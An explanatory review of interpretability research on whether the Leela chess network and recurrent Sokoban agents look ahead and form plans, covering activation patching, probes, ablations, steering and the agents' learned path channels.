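Jenner and colleagues switched off the search and studied only the policy network, which still plays well without it. A slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best humans.

The network, called Leela here, is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A language model keeps a separate set of activations for each token in a text, and Leela keeps one for each of the board's 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads first move information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. Leela scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. For example, the score for moving the rook from d4 to h4 depends on the final activations at d4 and h4.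 This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that earlier layers might also represent *future* moves on the squares those moves involve.

Leela learned from searches guided by an earlier network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the target for each move is its share of the search's visits. For example, if 744 of 800 visits went to the knight move, Leela would learn to give that move a probability of 0.93. In effect, training teaches the network to predict the result of a search in a single pass.

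Training on the search's visit counts could explain any look-ahead inside Leela. The counts depend on what happens many moves later, so a network that reproduced part of the search's calculation would predict them better. But the targets don't include the positions that the search passed through, and a network could also predict the counts by recognising patterns that tend to go with good moves. The usefulness of look-ahead in training therefore doesn't show that Leela does it. Leela is also a poor test of whether look-ahead can arise from rewards alone, because every target came from a program that had the rules of chess built in and used them to search.

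### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. They filtered these using Leela (109 million weights) and a much weaker network (390,000 weights). They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10 per cent, because a simple heuristic might be enough to solve it. They also discarded it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50 per cent, because it is hard to look for a line of play in the activations without knowing which line to look for. Finally, they kept only puzzles where the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, because the third move is predictable only if the second is.

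About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained after filtering. Puzzles with sacrifices like the one on g6 were more likely to pass the filters. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent before filtering.

### Three experiments on one puzzle

The patching experiment needs a second version of each puzzle in which the winning move no longer works. A program generated a few hundred variants of each position, each with a small change such as an added pawn, and kept one that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10 per cent while barely affecting the weak network. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, where a pawn would stand between the rook on h4 and the king, so White would lose the knight for nothing.

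Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered version into the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect, as expected, since the inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, the square whose activations Leela uses to score the knight move. In the middle layers, it comes from patching h4.

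The averages over all puzzles show the same progression. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of patching the most influential of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. That lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

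In the knight puzzle, h4 is empty in both versions, so any difference there must come from information that earlier layers brought from h6. Patching alone can't show whether that information is about the future, such as "a rook arriving here gives mate", or about the present, such as "the line from here to h8 has an extra obstacle".

Jenner and colleagues next traced how the information gets from h4 to g6. They patched the attention heads one at a time and found that patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a far larger effect than patching any other. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, each of which controls how much information one square receives from another. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, that is the weight from h4 to g6.

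Setting this one weight in head L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one weight is striking because the network has about 1.5 million attention weights. But it occurs only in a minority of puzzles, so L12H12 is probably not the only route.

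Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves. In a rook head, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a rook could reach from it. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after a future move.

To test this, the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that lands there, except what goes to the square the piece comes from. In the knight puzzle, this would block everything that leaves h4 through the rook heads except what goes to d4. Leela could then still account for the rook's move to h4, but not for the check it would give from there. The researchers measured the effect on puzzles with longer solutions, which leave more to work out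 after the third move. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of other pieces or a random square had little effect.

The last experiment asked whether the activations contain the third move itself. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that takes the landing square of the first move, t₁, and estimates where the third move will land, t₃:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁) + c ).

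Here h_y is the activations of square y, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. Given g6 in the knight puzzle, the probe should score h4 highest. On puzzles it was not trained on, the probe found the right square 92 per cent of the time using activations from layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights.

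Together, the experiments make a strong case for look-ahead. The probe shows that Leela represents a future move, and the patching and ablation results show that activations on that move's square affect its choice of the current move. The case depends on these results agreeing, because each one alone has a plausible alternative explanation.

### How far the choice of puzzles affects the result

The effects are generally much stronger in puzzles where the opponent captures on the square the first piece has just moved to. When the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the special weight in L12H12 has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. The most dramatic finding therefore applies largely to sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices might involve more look-ahead, or that the components they found happen to specialise in them.

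The difficulty filter also doesn't establish that the selected puzzles require look-ahead. A network with 390,000 weights might fail to solve a puzzle because the solution requires look-ahead, or because it requires one of the many patterns that a network almost 300 times larger has room to store. Every selected puzzle also has a predictable reply and a third move that Leela would play, so 92 per cent is close to a best case for the probe.

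None of this explains why h4 should matter more than the other squares. Jenner and colleagues chose the filters by inspecting puzzles and didn't tune them to the interpretability results. The selection mainly limits how far the findings generalise. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They note that they tested only one line of play per puzzle, that they can't describe the algorithm precisely, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

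### Longer lines and competing lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Patching the square of the fifth move affects the first move in most types of puzzle, though the size of the effect varies greatly. For the seventh move, the effect is small and the probe does only slightly better than on a network with random weights. These methods therefore seem unable to detect look-ahead beyond seven moves, four of them by the solver.

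L12H12 also carries information back from later moves. It responds most strongly when a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there and the solver then moves to another square, whether these are moves one to three or three to five. This suggests that Leela has learned something more general than a collection of three-move tricks. But L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head stands out.

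Cruz also looked for evidence of search, in which the network compares more than one line of play. He selected positions in which Leela gave a probability of at least 30 per cent to each of two first moves, and a high probability to a particular continuation of each. After he excluded checkmates and overlapping squares, only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the *other* line.

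This is some evidence of search, because we would expect it if Leela evaluated both lines and compared them. But the probabilities must add up to one, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. Leela could produce the same result by scoring each line separately and comparing the scores only at the end. That would still be search in a minimal sense, because two possible futures affect one choice, but it would not resemble Leela's external tree search, which uses what it has found so far to decide which line to explore next. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups Cruz plots.

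*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that Leela processes moves separately. Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a different Leela network, which solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles without search. They trained simpler components to imitate each attention and feed-forward part of BT4 while using only a few units at a time. Many of these units, called *features*, correspond to something a chess player could name, such as an opposing knight or a square that the player's bishop can reach. Lin and colleagues then suppressed features and recorded what changed, which let them map the features that support each move. They call this map a reasoning pathway.

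One of their examples has the same knight sacrifice and rook mate as the puzzle above. The pathway for the knight move includes features at g6 indicating that the black pawn can capture there, features at h4 for the rook's attack, and a late attention feature that brings information about the attack back to g6. This closely matches what Jenner and colleagues found, even though the network is different and the method doesn't require researchers to choose h4 in advance.

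Lin and colleagues then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the two most likely moves in a position. The average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) was 7.05 per cent, or about 13 shared features. In positions with a clear favourite, it was 1.63 per cent, or about three features. Suppressing a feature affected later features in its own pathway much more than those in the other pathway.

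They describe this as parallel reasoning. The finding supports the idea that the network works on several moves at once, but it isn't direct evidence that the network compares their consequences. Leela scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends, so different moves would probably depend on different features even if the network never looked ahead. The overlap is largest, at 13.7 per cent, when both moves start from the same square.

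None of these results settles whether Leela plans. Cruz says explicitly that his experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When later layers override the solution

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues, in a 2026 revision of their paper, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though a middle layer favours the right move. To get a full set of move probabilities from each layer, they set the outputs of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the part of the network that scores moves. These probabilities are generally a better guide to play in later layers.

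In 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, at least one of Leela's middle layers ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. Leela solves 23,601 puzzles under the same filters, so forgetting is common. In 45.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the line the network drops ends in checkmate.

Look-ahead appears to be working in many of the forgotten puzzles, though the middle layers may have solved some of them by luck. Their preferences change a lot from layer to layer, and a layer biased towards checks and captures would often pick a sacrifice without calculating anything. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles. Patching again showed that the third move's square was unusually important. Zeroing the special weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases, and had a larger effect than zeroing the rest of the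 head in 61.6 per cent. The probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward step displaces it. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela usually replaces the first move of that line with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

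To test this, they added a vector to the activations in layer 13 that reduces the weight Leela places on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The same change raised its score on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, as it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random vectors of the same size did much worse.

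These results show that a preference for safety can affect whether Leela plays the solution. They are weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions Leela had already found by looking ahead. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network should solve more of them anyway, and steering with the same vector also led Leela to solve 34.4 per cent of the puzzles it had not solved at any layer. Sandmann and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and don't claim to know how the network implements the preference.

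Alternatively, Leela may only have been doing what it was trained to do. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught Leela to play the solution, so its failure to play it was an error even by the standard of its training.

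A network can contain an algorithm that finds the right move and still not act on the result. In one forgotten puzzle, Leela gives the correct move a probability of 5.8 per cent, which falls to 1.0 per cent when Sandmann and colleagues cut the connection in L12H12. Look-ahead therefore makes the move more likely, but something else outweighs it. Since planning includes acting on the result, Leela at best plans in some positions and not in others, even though the same look-ahead mechanism is active in both. So a wrong move isn't good evidence that a network can't look ahead, and finding a look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

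### How much of a transition model is there?

Leela has a state representation, but it receives the board as input, unlike networks that learn chess from lists of moves. The question is how much Leela has learned about what moves do.

The input also supplies part of that information. Along with the pieces on a square, Leela receives a list of 64 numbers that shows which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move on an empty board. The list for d4 contains a 1 for each of the 35 squares that a rook (14), bishop (13) or knight (eight) could reach, a −1 for d4 itself and a 0 for the other 28. The program also removes illegal moves from the output, so Leela can be wrong about which moves are legal in the current position without playing an illegal one.

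The lists are the same in every position and don't distinguish between pieces. For example, the list for d4 marks both h4, which a rook could reach, and e6, which a knight could reach. Leela still has to learn how each piece moves, when another piece blocks the path, and how a move changes the board. The piece-movement heads show that it has learned much of how each piece moves, though they are less surprising than they would be in a network that had to learn the geometry of the board without the lists.

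There is also good evidence that Leela applies these rules to moves it hasn't made. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the square that a piece would reach only on the third move. Blocking the heads for that type of piece did much more damage than blocking the others. The simplest explanation is that Leela computes what the piece would attack from that square. The experiment is not conclusive, because these heads probably have other functions too, and the blocked information might include facts about the current position.

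Lin and colleagues came closer to editing a rule directly. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, and the black rook on f7 can't recapture because a knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 has a feature that marks the squares such a rook defends along its row, and here it is active at g7 but not at h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, and left the board unchanged. The probability BT4 gave the queen move fell from 28.75 to 9.32 per cent.

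This edit is similar to the one proposed earlier for the robot on the grid. It shows that BT4 uses information about where an opposing piece could move. But it was tested on only one position, with a one-move solution, and the edited information is about whether a reply is possible, not what the board would look like afterwards.

That difference matters in the knight puzzle. Before White moves, the pawn on h7 stands between h4 and the king, so a rook on h4 would not give check. The mate works only because the pawn leaves h7 when it captures on g6. A network with a transition model could represent the board after the capture and find that the h-file is open. A network without one could instead have learned a template that calls for the knight sacrifice when the king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7, Black can safely answer a knight check on g6 only by capturing the knight, and a rook can reach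 the h-file. The template could still activate a representation of the rook's move to h4, and that representation could affect the choice of the first move.

The experiments do not distinguish between these two possibilities. The probes decode where pieces will land, not which squares will be empty or which lines will be open. Cruz's probes can also decode the opponent's moves, but this doesn't show that the network represents the board positions those moves would produce. His work on competing lines of play covers two moves that Leela rates about equally, whereas a transition model should also cover moves that Leela rates poorly.

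Leela therefore seems to have parts of a transition model. It has learned how different pieces move, it appears to apply this knowledge to pieces before they arrive on a square, and at least one Leela network changes its choice of move when researchers edit a fact about which squares a piece defends. This goes beyond representing future moves, and it is evidence against the view that Leela only matches whole positions to memorised moves. But it is far from showing that Leela can predict the next board for any legal move, or that it chooses moves by doing so. Leela gives only limited support to the co-occurrence and reliance claims, though it isn't a counterexample to either.

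A more direct test would be to train a probe to read the board after a given sequence of moves, including bad ones, from Leela's activations, and compare it with a probe trained on the input alone. In the knight puzzle, where h7 is the crucial square, if the activations represent h7 as empty for the line with the knight sacrifice and occupied for a line with a quiet move, Leela represents how moves change the board. A researcher could then edit that representation so that the pawn stays on h7. If Leela relies on it, Leela should become less likely to choose the sacrifice.

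## Does a Sokoban agent trained without a model form plans?

Unlike Leela, some agents learn from rewards alone, without imitating a search. The most closely studied one plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each box stands on a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull boxes or push two at once. In the small puzzle below, R is the player, B is a box, T is a target and # is a wall. Walls also surround the grid.

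```
4   .  .  .  #  #  #  #
3   .  R  B  T  .  B  T
2   .  .  .  #  #  #  #
1   .  .  .  #  #  #  #
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

To solve the puzzle, the player pushes the first box down from c3 to c2, walks into the corridor, pushes the second box onto g3, and then comes back to push the first box up and across to d3. The first push is right only because the player needs to walk through the corridor later. The obvious first move, pushing the first box right onto the target at d3, loses because the box blocks the corridor and the player can only push it further in, so the second box never reaches its target. Pushing the first box up to c4 also loses, because the player can't get above it to push it down again.

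In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so many moves are irreversible, as *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) notes. One wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable, which is why Sokoban is a common benchmark for planning.

### A network that runs several times per move

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 Sokoban puzzles, each with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area. The agent earned 10 points for completing a puzzle and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. So the losing push in the puzzle above earns an immediate point.

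Each layer of a DRC keeps a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square. To update a square, the layer combines the current picture, its own memory and the output of the layer below, using information from that square and its eight neighbours. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs all three of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If iₜ is the encoded picture at step t, sₜ is the memory and f is one tick, then

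sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

Information can travel one square per layer, or nine squares per move. A shortcut also gives every square a summary of the whole board. After the last tick, further layers turn the activations into a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the state's value.

The DRC is model-free, but its architecture can predict next states. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC as the transition model of a model-based agent.

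### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of puzzles it had not seen before. A large conventional network solved 96 per cent, and I2A, an agent with a learned transition model, solved 84 per cent. When the researchers trained DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 puzzles, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new puzzles than on the training puzzles, compared with 33.5 points lower for a DRC with one layer and one tick. DRC(3,3)'s performance also fell by only 3.5 per cent on puzzles with seven boxes.

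Bush and colleagues cite work by Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) in which DRC agents outperformed MuZero, which learns a transition model and searches with it, in Sokoban. An agent therefore doesn't need a separate model to play Sokoban well, but the comparison doesn't show what the DRC does instead. Explicit search still does better given enough time. A nine-layer DRC solved 80 per cent of the hardest puzzles in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent in ten hours.

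To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle, so the picture stayed the same while the network kept running. Performance on medium-difficulty puzzles improved by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network, without a memory laid out like the board, didn't improve.

The agent also seems to take thinking time without being forced to. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC(3,3) and noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Most of these cycles start within the first five steps of a puzzle, and six forced thinking steps removed about 75 per cent of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then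 followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of puzzles. They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often these agents stood still instead of circling, while the combined number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant.

This is good evidence that training rewards the pauses because they give the network time to compute. The extra time mainly prevents hasty pushes. Without it, the agent pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early in puzzles that it solves only with six thinking steps.

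But the network could be computing something much simpler than a plan. In the puzzle above, it might have learned a reflex never to push a box into a corridor that has another box further in. Information about the far box would take time to travel along the corridor, so a network with this reflex would also benefit from thinking time, and need more of it in longer corridors. Bush and colleagues found this pattern in puzzles of the same design. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. They interpret the extra steps as a search that has further to go, but the reflex would produce the same result.

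### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside a DRC(3,3), which they had trained for 250 million steps. They tested their three conditions for planning in turn (forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them), and assumed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will enter the square again and, if so, from which direction it will do so next.
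- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction it will do so next.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent is going to solve the puzzle above as described, the box push direction at the start is down for c3, up for c2, right for f3 and never for every other square. After the first push, the value for c3 changes to right, because the next box to leave c3 will go onto the target. The two maps therefore show where things will go, but not the order of the moves or more than one future push from a square.

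The simplest probe predicts which of the five values a square has from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for it. With only 160 weights, the probe has little capacity to solve puzzles itself. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture. They scored the probes by macro F1 because most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. For each value, F1 combines the share of predictions of that value that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five values, so a probe that always predicts "never" scores just under 0.2.

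The table shows averages calculated from the scores that Bush and colleagues give for each value. Ranges cover the three layers.

| Fact | Probe's input | Probe sees one square | Probe sees 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | Raw picture | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Agent approach direction | Activations | 0.80–0.86 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Box push direction | Raw picture | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Box push direction | Activations | 0.87–0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |

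The one-square baseline is easy to beat because a picture of an empty square gives almost no information about whether a route will cross it. The 3×3 baseline is fairer, and probes that read activations still beat it easily. Widening a probe's view helps much less when it reads activations than when it reads the picture, which suggests that the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

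Taufeeque and colleagues got similar results with their own agent on hard puzzles. Their probes had F1 scores of 0.86 for box directions and 0.72 for the agent's directions. The box probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. In Leela, by contrast, little evidence of look-ahead remained by the seventh move.

### How the plans develop

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks, some paths grew forwards from a box and others grew backwards from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once until the two paths meet.

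In the corridor puzzles, the decoded path for the agent grew from the box at the far end back to the entrance. When the path reached the target at the entrance, the plan for the nearer box changed from pushing it onto the target to pushing it out of the way. The reflex described above would need only a signal that the corridor held another box, but the probes decoded a route spreading along the corridor, which the agent later walked.

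Other examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans. In one puzzle, the first decoded route took a box into a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box, and a longer route replaced it within a few ticks. In others, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one was rerouted to a different target. When the researchers added walls mid-game, the decoded routes changed to go around them. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of their five examples. Paths even formed on boards with no player, though the network sometimes lost these plans after many steps.

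Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They illustrate each pattern with five handmade puzzles, which is enough to show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. Taufeeque and colleagues found a puzzle in which their agent never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target, so the network doesn't always resolve such conflicts.

The evidence that plans improve over time is more systematic. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 puzzles, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they compared the decoded plan with what the agent went on to do. The match improved for both facts in all three layers. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the F1 score for box directions rose by 0.96 points per step while the agent walked in circles and by 0.60 points at comparable moments when it didn't. Part of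 this difference may be because the plans were worse when a cycle began (51 against 68 points) and so had more room to improve.

These scores measure how well a plan predicts the agent's behaviour, so they would rise even if the network were gradually settling on a bad plan. But the agent also solves more puzzles after thinking, which suggests that the plans themselves improve.

### Changing the plans

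To test whether the agent acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles where the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 where it can push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter option. To steer it onto the longer one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

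| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | Trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors work much better than the random ones, and in the examples the decoded plan also switches to the long route. But the random vectors succeed surprisingly often. For the agent's path, their success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some must have worked quite well. Disrupting the short route is apparently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The evidence is weakest for box routes in layer 1, where the trained vectors are only about 25 percentage points ahead.

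Another experiment used 200 corridor puzzles that the agent never solves without thinking time. The researchers edited the activations at the corridor entrance to indicate that the agent would later step onto that square. In layer 2, this edit was highly effective at getting the agent to solve the puzzles, which requires pushing the nearer box out of the way. This is direct evidence of look-ahead, because an edit about a later step changed where the agent pushed a box now. It also suggests that the network checks one part of a plan against another, because the edit did not specify a new direction for the box.

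Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on standard hard puzzles and got the opposite ranking. They edited the direction stored at the current square of a box or the agent, then checked whether the box or agent moved in the new direction. The edit worked in 49.3 per cent of cases for boxes but only 7.1 per cent for the agent. Counting a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the figures to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent.

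The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differ. Bush and colleagues marked a whole route as unavailable in puzzles with two clear options, and repeated this at every step. In most hard puzzles, the agent's path matters mainly for getting to the next push. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore suggest that the network prioritizes box directions and uses the agent's directions as secondary guidance. They also found that edits to box directions tended to fail when the new direction would have got the box stuck, and that the agent usually returned to a better plan when the editing stopped. This could mean that the network rejects bad plans, though they note that the unedited squares still held information that contradicted the edit.

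### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues also examined the agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent could solve only with five thinking steps. This count was strongly correlated with how well the probes could read the agent's plans. The agent began to benefit reliably from thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

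This result fits the idea that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plans, but it is weaker evidence than the intervention results. Many abilities improve early in training, so any two of them would be correlated across checkpoints. The relationship may also change later in training. In the run that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the benefit of thinking time on medium-difficulty puzzles levelled off and then slowly declined, possibly because the agent had learned when to pause on its own.

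### How well does the agent meet the three conditions?

The best-supported condition is that the agent acts on its plans. Two teams altered the plans in separately trained agents, and the agents' behaviour changed, although altering the plan for the agent's own path had much less effect in hard puzzles. The evidence that the agent forms plans is also strong, because simple probes can read connected routes long before the agent follows them.

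The claim that the agent evaluates its plans rests mainly on examples. The corridor experiment adds some causal support, but it shows only that a later step can rule out a present push, not that the network predicts how each plan would turn out and uses those predictions to choose. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for representations of the value of competing plans and found none. The number of thinking steps a puzzle needed was also only weakly related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

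The network may instead keep one plan and repair it when parts of it conflict. This would still count as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition if detecting a conflict counts as predicting a consequence. It would be search only if the network compared the old route with the new one, and neither team has found such a comparison.

### A network without memory and a different game

A network can form plans without the DRC's memory. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which processes each picture from scratch. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, and a probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 0.85. The plan improved from layer to layer within a single pass, mostly in the first four layers. The network solved 59 per cent of medium-difficulty puzzles, compared with 77 per cent for the DRC. It can represent a long plan,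 but it can't benefit from thinking time, the behaviour that first suggested planning in the DRC, because it keeps nothing from one step to the next.

Bush and colleagues also report preliminary probing evidence of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a game in which the player collects food in a maze while being chased by ghosts. This extends the finding to a game where the outcome depends on more than the player's moves. But a maze, like a Sokoban board, suits a network whose memory has the same layout as the game. The researchers say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

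### Knowing one's own future moves is not a transition model

Even if the agent meets all three conditions, the probes don't show that it has a transition model, because both facts they read are about what the agent will do. At the start of the corridor puzzle, a perfect probe would read "down" at c3. It would not show that pushing the box right would put it on d3 and close the corridor, because the agent isn't going to make that push. Box push directions come closer to a transition model than the agent's own directions, since they describe how objects in the environment will move, but they cover only the pushes the agent will make.

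Bush and colleagues argue that the activations can perhaps be seen as an "implicit" model of the environment, because they represent sequences of actions and predict their relevant consequences. The routes the network abandons are the best evidence for this. If it drops a route because the box would cut the agent off, it must have some information about the result of a push that the agent never makes. However, the probes show only that the route disappears, not that the network predicts the corridor would be blocked. A learned rule against certain arrangements of boxes and walls could have the same effect.

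A probe for the result of any proposed push, including bad ones, would test the claim more directly. Even if the probe failed, the network's kernels could still encode the rules of movement. These small grids of weights pass information between neighbouring squares and so control where a route can extend.

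## Does the Sokoban agent's planning use a learned model of how moves work?

If the Sokoban network has learned a rule for where each push leads, the rule should be in its kernels. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced many of these kernels in the DRC(3,3) network from Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper. They followed the plan from the picture of the board to the agent's next move, so their work can help show both whether the network contains such a rule and whether it uses the rule to plan.

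### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A *channel* is one of these numbers mapped across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and classified 59 as *path channels*, which hold the plan. Twenty of these mark where the agent will push a box in a particular direction. For example, strong activation of a box-down channel at c3 means that the agent will push a box down from c3. Another ten mark where the agent itself will move, and the remaining 29 combine several directions. Of the 37 channels that are not path channels, 16 mark the next move or the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, and 21 have no clear meaning.

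The path channels can hold more than one future push from the same square. In the corridor puzzle from the previous section, the agent pushes the first box down from c3 on its third move and pushes it right from c3, onto the target, on its 17th. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels cover moves ten to fifty, so a short-term channel can mark c3 as "down" while a long-term channel marks it as "right". The pending push down suppresses the short-term channel for "right". After the agent pushes the box down, the suppression ends and "right" passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

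To check their labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. For box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations. Predictions from the current board alone reached only 0.21, so these channels mainly carry information about the future.

The network then converts the box plan into a move. One kernel copies the box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted one square up, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. The agent channels also build a path from the agent to the box. Four more channels extract the move planned at the agent's square, and another four spread that move across the board, where the output layers read it.

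### How a route grows

Kernels in the encoder, the part of the network that first processes the picture, start short pieces of route. They activate squares leading away from a box in the direction of a possible push, and squares leading backward from a target, from which a push would bring a box closer to it.

*Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these pieces. If a box-right channel is active at b2, the kernel activates the same channel at c2, where a push from b2 would put the box. Another kernel works backwards, from c2 to b2. Turn kernels pass activation to a different direction, so that a box arriving at c2 can next go up. Turn kernels have smaller weights than the kernels that extend a route straight, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them.

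A simplified version of the update for direction a at square x is

h_a(x) ← w·[h_a(x − d_a) + h_a(x + d_a)] + v·Σ h_b(x − d_b) − m·Σ h_b(x) + e_a(x),

where h is activation and both sums run over the other directions b. The displacement d_a is one square in direction a. The first term extends straight routes forwards and backwards, the second adds turns, the third makes directions compete on the same square, and e_a adds signals from boxes, targets and walls. The real network passes these quantities through several gates, which multiply and limit them.

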